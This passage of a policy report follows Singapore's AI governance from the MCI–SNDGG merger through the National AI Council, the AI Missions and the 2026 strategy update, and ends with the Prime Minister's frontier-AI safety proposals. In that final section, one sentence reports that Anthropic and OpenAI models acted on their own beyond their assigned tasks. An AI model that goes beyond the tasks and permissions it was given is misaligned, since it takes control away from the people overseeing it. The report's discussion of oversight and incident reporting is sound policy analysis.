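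The licence he rejected is an extreme case, because hardly any product could meet that standard. He did not discuss milder obligations, such as compulsory testing or incident reports for the most powerful models. The strategy left room for changes to the law but set no test for when voluntary guidance should become binding.

### The merger and the new name

Before the merger, SNDGG was responsible for the Smart Nation strategy, digital government services and the development of new technology. MCI handled the digital economy, digital inclusion, cybersecurity, and the regulation of data, digital infrastructure and online content. The announcement, MDDI's *Smart Nation and Digital Government Group and MCI to merge* (2023), gave the "cross-cutting nature of digital developments" as the reason for the merger.

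The two sides had recently worked together to launch AI Trailblazers, a scheme to encourage the use of generative AI in companies and agencies, according to GovInsider's *Singapore's Smart Nation group to merge with digital development agencies* (2023). They also shared a minister, Josephine Teo, who was both minister for communications and information and minister in charge of Smart Nation. She kept both posts. Janil Puthucheary remained in charge of GovTech, and the statutory boards kept their status and structure.

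In May 2024, as Wong prepared to succeed Lee as prime minister, the government announced as part of its cabinet changes that MCI would become MDDI on 8 July (MLex's *Singapore's communications ministry to become digital development ministry to reflect broader scope* (2024)). Teo said the ministry would continue to coordinate government information and public communications (Mothership's *Renaming of MCI to MDDI a 'meaningful & timely move'* (2024)).

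Neil Parekh, a member of Parliament, asked in August what had led to the change and how it would add urgency to digital development. In a written reply, MDDI (2024) called the name "a natural progression from our expanded work scope" after the previous October's merger, and said it reflected "the role we already play". The reply described existing work, from digital trade agreements to broadband upgrades, and did not list any powers or functions added with the new name.

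The budget also suggests that the real transfer came before July. In the estimates for the financial year beginning April 2024, MCI's development budget rose from S$44.6 million to S$327.3 million, while the PMO's fell from S$265.2 million to S$62.0 million (Singapore Ministry of Finance, 2024). The most likely cause is that spending on government digital systems moved from the PMO to MCI.

### Part of the PMO, administered by the ministry

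The merger announcement placed the Smart Nation Group in the PMO, with MCI administering it. Official descriptions have since differed on where the group sits. MDDI's August 2025 recruitment notice, *Senior Assistant Director / Deputy Director (Research), National AI Group* (2025), places it "within" the ministry. A later MDDI notice, *DD/SAD/AD/SM (Policy and Strategy), National AI Group*, returns to the older wording and describes the group as part of the PMO. That notice must date from 2026 because it mentions the National AI Council.

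Singapore's rules on ministerial responsibility allow a unit to belong formally to the PMO but answer to another minister. A notification in the government gazette lists the prime minister's departments and subjects, and he keeps responsibility only for those he has not assigned to someone else (Legal Wires' *Constitution of the Republic of Singapore (Ministerial Responsibility) Notification 2025*). Legal Wires does not list the departments, so it is unclear from its summary whether the Smart Nation Group is one of them.

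The ministry holds the Smart Nation budget. In the Singapore government's *Revenue and Expenditure Estimates* (2026), the Smart Nation Group "comes under the MDDI Headquarters", with S$118.1 million and 278 staff for the 2026 financial year, up from 191 staff two years earlier. GovTech's S$669.3 million is also in MDDI's budget. The Strategy Group remains in the PMO's budget, with S$60.5 million and 149 staff. The description of its work covers population and climate change but does not mention AI.

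GovTech's parent body changed more slowly, at least in official listings. In April 2024, six months after the merger, the Singapore Government Directory still placed GovTech under SNDGG in the PMO. SNDGG's permanent secretary chaired GovTech's board, and one of MCI's permanent secretaries was a member. By October 2025, the directory's *Government Technology Agency* listing described it as a statutory board under MDDI. Members of Parliament now also direct questions about GovTech to MDDI. In August 2026, one asked the MDDI minister about a restructuring in which, according to MDDI, GovTech had retrenched 93 officers.

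In practice, the Smart Nation Group belongs to MDDI. As of July 2026, the Parliament of Singapore's page *Mrs Josephine Teo* listed her as both minister for digital development and information and minister in charge of the group.

### From National AI Office to National AI Group

The unit responsible for AI moved with the rest. It began in 2019 as the National AI Office, inside SNDGO. The AI Group seems to be an intermediate name, and appears in an undated recruitment notice on a job board, Smart Nation Singapore's *Manager / Senior Manager (Government AI), AI Group*. The unit developed and implemented the AI strategy, and reported through the permanent secretary for Smart Nation to a committee of ministers. The notice still refers to the National AI Projects, which suggests that it predates NAIS 2.0.

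By May 2024 the unit was called the National AI Group, and its Singapore Government Directory entry, *National AI Group*, listed it under MCI. Its head, Chief AI Officer He Ruimin, still had a PMO email address. In March 2026 the directory listed him as Government Chief AI Officer, with an MDDI email address and the same office address.

The group's main task is to carry out NAIS 2.0 with other agencies, companies and researchers. According to the 2026 MDDI notice, its policy team also tracks whether AI programmes are working, checks that agencies' plans fit together and helps find money and staff for them.

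### One ministry for promotion and regulation

The government justified the merger by saying that digital policy no longer divides neatly between public services, the economy and regulation. Forbes and colleagues agree that the renamed ministry brings these functions into "a coherent policy framework". The argument is plausible for generative AI, where the same model may help a civil servant write a letter, give a company a new product and raise questions about personal data. But neither source gives an example of a decision that the merger made faster or better.

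One possible drawback is distance from the prime minister. The government had originally put the Smart Nation offices in the PMO to tighten coordination, so a ministry might find it harder to make other ministries cooperate. GovInsider's report on the merger does not quote anyone making this objection, and the effect may have been small, since Josephine Teo was in charge of Smart Nation before the merger.

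One minister is now responsible for both promoting and regulating AI. According to its official description, the Smart Nation Group develops digital technology and also regulates data and online activities. MCI was already responsible for both the digital economy and the rules for data before the merger, and IMDA, its media and infocomm regulator, still has both tasks. The merger added the national AI strategy and the government's own technology agency to the same portfolio.

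Other regulators limit the conflict of interest for private companies. The finance and health regulators, for example, handle AI in their own fields and answer to other ministers. The government's own use of AI has fewer outside checks. GovTech builds AI systems for public agencies and also regulates how those agencies buy technology and protect data. The Model AI Governance Framework applies only to private organisations, and NAIS 2.0 promised public agencies "facilitative policy guidelines" but no independent reviewer.

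## The National AI Council and the updated strategy, 2025 to 2026

In September 2025 Poh Li San, a member of Parliament, asked whether the government planned a national AI task force to create solutions for industry and make a global impact. MDDI (2025) replied on 26 September that AI is a general-purpose technology whose value depends on how people use it in different settings. NAIS 2.0 therefore encouraged the main organisations in each field to take ownership, and did "not presume that a centralised entity is best suited for this purpose". The government would step in where that helped. MDDI's example was a centre of excellence in manufacturing, where companies, researchers and start-ups work on problems such as quality checks and predictive maintenance. Other industries would probably need different tools, some of which they could buy off the shelf.

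On 12 February 2026, Wong, by then both prime minister and finance minister, announced a National AI Council (NAIC) in his Budget speech and said he would chair it.

### What had changed

Wong gave his reasons in the speech, *Harness AI As A Strategic Advantage*. He said that AI systems were starting to write their own code, and that Singapore would fall behind if uncertainty paralysed it. More than 60 firms had set up AI centres of excellence in the country, but he wanted to move beyond pilots and isolated experiments: "We must organise at a national level." He said Singapore's advantage lay in deploying AI quickly and responsibly, not in building the largest models. For that, agencies had to align research funding, regulation and investment promotion, and companies needed sandboxes, controlled settings for testing new products under adjusted rules.

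He did not mention the September reply or cite any evaluation of the earlier approach. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Poh had asked about a body that would create AI solutions, and the council is a committee of ministers that does not build them. But the emphasis shifted from relying on each industry to work out its own approach in September to having ministers choose priority sectors and remove obstacles for them in February.

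### Who sits on the council and what it can do

Besides Wong, the council's members are Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong and ministers Ong Ye Kung (health), Josephine Teo (digital development and information), Tan See Leng (manpower), Chee Hong Tat (national development) and Jeffrey Siow (transport, acting), according to Mothership's *S'pore to establish National AI Council, to be chaired by PM Wong* (2026). The education minister is not on the list, although Wong named the education ministry as one of four working on AI adoption and skills.

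The council is an "inter-ministerial committee" with three functions, according to the Singapore government's *Harnessing AI As A Strategic Advantage* (2026). It directs the national AI strategy and oversees the national AI Missions, programmes to transform whole sectors with AI. It commissions Missions in sectors with room to grow. It also "unlocks" regulations and resources so that companies and agencies can develop and deploy AI faster.

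Unlocking regulations and resources could affect ministries most, since they control most of the rules and money involved, but the budget documents do not explain how the council would do it. They mention no power to overrule a ministry or regulator, no separate budget, no secretariat and no duty to publish decisions. The council may not need formal powers, because its chairman leads the cabinet and runs the finance ministry, and several members run ministries whose rules might have to change.

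The council also offsets any distance the 2023 merger put between the prime minister and AI policy, because Wong now directs the AI agenda himself. The staff remain at MDDI.

How work is divided below the council is only partly clear. MDDI's minister announced the 2026 update to the strategy. The ministry's National AI Group is the unit most likely to prepare the council's papers, but neither the budget documents nor the update mentions it. GovTech builds AI tools for the public service. The National Research Foundation supports the national research plan and, like MDDI, has an interest in AI Singapore. In July, CNA's *NTU provost Christian Wolfrum appointed to lead Singapore's national AI programme* (2026) reported comments from both on Wolfrum's appointment to lead AI Singapore. Enterprise Singapore and Digital Industry Singapore run Champions of AI, a scheme that helps leading companies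 rebuild their operations around AI.

The Strategy Group does not appear in the budget documents or the update. It may well advise Wong on AI, because planning across ministries is its job.

### The four Missions

The Missions cover four sectors that together produced around 40% of Singapore's GDP in 2025. That figure is not an estimate of how much AI will add. The table lists what the Singapore government wanted from each Mission in May 2026, next to the closest project from the first strategy.

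| Mission | Aims | Closest earlier project |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced manufacturing | Faster product development; more productive factories and supply chains | None |
| Financial services | Fight financial crime; build financial management tools; pilot new cross-border payments | The finance programme of 2021 |
| Connectivity | Automate air traffic management; streamline the port; move goods and passengers more smoothly | Freight planning |
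| Healthcare | Support diagnosis and clinical decisions; use resources better; give patients personal guidance | Chronic disease |

Wong had promised that each Mission would have "clear objectives and tangible outcomes". Three months later, the government had described the Missions' aims but had not set numerical targets, deadlines or budgets. On 20 May it still wrote that Singapore "will launch" the Missions, and it did not name a lead agency or a first problem to tackle for any of them. It is unclear how far the Missions had progressed by December.

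Manufacturing has the most groundwork in place. The centre of excellence that MDDI cited in its reply to Poh opened in September 2024 and had supported close to 30 firms by May 2026. It also develops shared models, such as one that predicts faults in rotating machinery, so that manufacturers don't have to build their own.

The 2019 projects started from specific tasks, whereas a Mission starts from a sector, and officials then work with industry to find problems "sharp enough to attract world-leading AI companies and talent". Four of the five original projects improved a public service, but the Missions mostly aim to improve economic competitiveness, and only the healthcare Mission centres on a public service. Municipal services, schools and border clearance have no Mission, although agencies continue to use AI in those fields.

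The Missions restore some of the focus the government gave up in 2023, when it shifted from projects to systems. They could also be easier to judge than that year's fifteen actions if the government publishes the problems it chooses and compares the results with existing practice, as researchers did in the SELENA+ eye-screening trials.

### The May 2026 update

Josephine Teo announced the update on 20 May at a technology summit. Officials had worked on it in April in Santa Cruz, California, with RAISE.SG, a network of more than 200 AI specialists with links to Singapore. Many of them work for leading AI companies and research institutions. The update keeps the ten enablers of NAIS 2.0 and gives each a "refreshed priority". MDDI's *Update to Singapore's National AI Strategy* (2026) sorts the priorities into three focus areas. Some priorities belong to more than one area, but the table lists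 each once.

| Focus area | Enabler | Main plans |
|---|---|---|
| Transforming sectors and the public service | Industry | Launch the Missions; help 10,000 enterprises move from trials to regular use over three years |
| | Government | Make AI a routine part of public sector work; have all officers take an AI literacy course |
| | Research | Open AI research centres; fund basic and applied research |
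| | Talent | Train 100,000 "AI bilingual" workers and 40,000 tech professionals over three years |
| | Data | Give researchers and companies access to the datasets that the Missions need |
| Wider adoption and a prepared workforce | Capabilities | Teach AI skills to people of all ages; merge the two agencies for jobs and skills |
| | Trusted environment | Improve testing and sector rules; assess the need for a general AI law |
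| Building an AI hub | Compute | Add a supercomputer; make AI more resource-efficient |
| | Ecosystem integration | Open Kampong AI, a dedicated AI park |
| | Leader in thought and action | Host international exchanges; help Southeast Asian neighbours deploy AI |

The government called the growing value of people who are not AI specialists "the biggest shift since 2023". It reasoned that AI has become easier to use, so more now depends on people who understand the problem AI is supposed to solve. AI bilingual workers are experts in another field who know enough about AI to use it to change how they work. The training starts with accountants and lawyers.

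The update does not mention the "data concierge" that the government considered in 2023 to broker access to official datasets. Instead, the government amended the Public Sector (Governance) Act to clarify how agencies can share data with outside organisations for public policy purposes. The amendments are due to take effect in the second half of 2026. As in 2023, the government did not name any datasets it would open.

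### Activity, use and effect

Most of the progress figures in the update measure activity. More than 70 leading companies had set up AI centres of excellence by May 2026, and five accelerator programmes had supported 165 start-ups. The government had committed over S$1 billion to public AI research and training from 2025 to 2030, about twice what it had reported spending on AI research in the five years to 2021.

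The centres do different kinds of work, so a count of them is not very informative. The 2023 plan was for companies to develop models, infrastructure and core products in Singapore. Sea, which owns the shopping site Shopee, fits that plan because it trains its own models for search, advertising and customer service. At Carro, a used-car marketplace, employees build AI agents to simplify everyday operations, which may be useful to the company but is very different from developing models.

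Pair, an AI assistant for the public service, had more than 73,000 monthly active users and had reached over 80% of public officers since its launch. Officers had also built more than 31,000 custom assistants on a separate platform. AI adoption rose from 4.2% in 2023 to 14.5% in 2024 among small and medium-sized enterprises, and from 44.0% to 62.5% among larger ones. NAIS 2.0 appeared only in December 2023, so it can explain only part of that growth.

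Evidence of the strategy's effects comes mainly from individual tools. The Singapore government reported that an assistant at the Urban Redevelopment Authority halved the time to prepare draft conditions for state land sales, and that a tool at the Land Transport Authority cut the time to report security weaknesses from two weeks per system to one day. A GovTech tool helps police block scam sites and prevents millions of scam attempts a month. At the manufacturer Sunningdale, early trials of a defect detection system suggested savings of more than S$150,000 a year for each product.

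These are worthwhile gains, but the government did not report what officials did with the time they saved or whether scam victims lost less money. It also did not estimate how much AI had raised productivity or wages across the economy. For Pair, the most widely used tool, it reported the number of users and assistants but not the time saved or the quality of work.

The update sets a five-year period for the 2023 target of 15,000 AI practitioners and reports "good momentum", but gives no current number of practitioners in Singapore. The government instead listed training schemes and the careers of individual researchers and founders. A count would have been more useful, especially alongside two new, larger training targets.

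The government wrote that more businesses and workers were adopting AI, but that most "remain in the experimentation phase" and few had seen returns across a whole enterprise. This finding comes from a McKinsey report on AI in 2025 and is not specific to Singapore. The government also warned of "K-shaped outcomes", in which a small group of firms, workers and countries pulls far ahead of the rest. Its plan for 10,000 enterprises is a response to both problems.

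### Jobs and the pace of adoption

The main worry about the adoption drive is that AI will replace workers, and ministers have acknowledged it. Gan, the deputy prime minister on the council, said that "growth may no longer generate jobs in the same way as before" and that some jobs might disappear, according to Marketing-Interactive. Wong promised in the Budget speech that every Singaporean willing to adapt and learn would continue to have a good job. In August he again pledged better jobs and investment in retraining (Stanciuc, 2026, *Singapore’s PM promises AI will lift workers, not leave them behind*).

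If Gan is right, Wong's promise will be hard to keep, because retraining helps people fill vacant jobs but does not ensure there are enough vacancies.

Wong gave his fullest answer at a conference on 12 October 2026. Devaraj (2026), in *S’pore seeks to be a better society enabled by AI*, reported that Tan Su Shan, chief executive of the bank DBS, asked whether Singapore was taking the harder road of adopting AI a bit more slowly to leave no one behind. Wong said it had chosen that road. He described a scenario in which companies deploy AI at scale over a decade or so, giving workers time to learn new skills and find other jobs. He said employers should warn staff of layoffs early enough for the unions to help. He argued that the alternative was mass unemployment around the world and a strong backlash against technology.

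Wong was also concerned about people starting their careers. New hires often learn by doing routine work that AI can take over, and formal training does not replace that learning. He therefore asked employers to keep training and mentoring junior staff while using AI to become more productive.

The decade is more a hope than a policy, because the pace depends largely on employers and on AI developers abroad. One of the government's own measures encourages firms to move sooner by letting them deduct four times their AI spending from their taxable income for two years, on up to S$50,000 of spending a year. The published conditions do not require a firm to train or keep its workers. Champions of AI includes workforce training but is for leading companies, while the deduction is open to businesses of any size.

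### Wong's safety proposals

In September 2026 Wong turned to the dangers of frontier AI, the most capable models. He wrote on the 22nd that AI "must always remain under human control and oversight", as quoted in AsiaOne's *AI holds huge promise, but humans must stay in control* (2026). That month Singapore joined 21 other countries and the European Commission in a declaration on the control of frontier models. According to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026), the signatories wanted companies to test models before release and use independent evaluation, and they wanted governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to consider an international institution.

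The subject had become more urgent in July, when Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that their models had acted on their own, beyond the tasks they had been given.

At the October conference, Wong called for an independent global watchdog that could audit AI systems and gradually tighten its requirements (Zaidi, 2026, *PM Wong calls for an independent global body to oversee AI policies*). Singapore has little power to create such a body because most frontier developers are in the United States and China.

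On 28 October, at a virtual leaders' meeting hosted by Norway and Finland, Wong made a smaller proposal for a pilot for reporting AI incidents. It was modelled on aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as accidents. He said that most knowledge about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, but that governments and businesses using the models also run into serious failures. Interested countries would first agree on categories of incident and what to record, then work out how to exchange reports securely. They would consider a wider framework only after testing what works, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026).

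Participation would be voluntary. Finland and Norway announced further talks between experts but set no timetable, and EconoTimes noted that they did not say in their statement whether countries had accepted the pilot. Shah (2026) reported in *AI can unlock opportunities for ASEAN and China* that, at a November summit of Southeast Asian leaders in Manila, Wong called for closer AI cooperation with China and sought the United Nations' support for responsible adoption.

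Singapore has a practical reason to look abroad because it depends on foreign models. In May, Teo (2026) warned in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange* that countries may come to rely on AI systems "they do not control and cannot fully inspect". A small country that buys its most capable models from foreign companies can regulate how people use them at home, but it has much less influence over how those companies build them.

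### Guidance, testing and law

The incident pilot follows the government's domestic approach of starting with a voluntary measure, learning from it and deciding later whether to go further. Singapore published governance frameworks for generative AI in 2024 and for AI agents, which carry out tasks with some autonomy, in 2026. According to the Singapore government, no other government had previously introduced such guidelines for agents. CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the government was running trials of agents and reviewing its frameworks to account for their growing autonomy.

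Testing is the other half of the domestic approach. In the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, independent firms check generative and agentic applications for risks before or during use. By May 2026, they had tested 30 applications from 14 sectors, and the government had used the lessons to write a guide for other developers. A global watchdog that audits models and tightens its requirements would go well beyond this, at least if its audits were mandatory.

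Careless companies can ignore voluntary guidance. The companies that submit products to outside testers are probably among the more careful ones, and 30 applications is a small number in a country where most larger enterprises use AI.

The government has responded that it prefers to test its assumptions through voluntary frameworks and sector guidance, but "will not hesitate to regulate or legislate where necessary and effective". It also argues that risks differ between fields such as finance, healthcare and transport, so each needs its own expertise. In May, Wong again argued for a middle course and said existing law was not designed for machines that make consequential decisions, according to VietnamPlus' *Singaporean PM calls for balance between AI safety, innovation*.

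The government is now assessing whether Singapore needs "horizontal" legislation, a single AI law for all sectors. This goes further than NAIS 2.0, which only allowed for the possibility of legal changes, but the update gives no timetable or criteria for the decision. Incident reporting would be a sensible place to start, since the update contains no general duty for companies in Singapore to report serious AI failures. Such a duty would also give the country more to contribute to the international exchange that Wong proposed.
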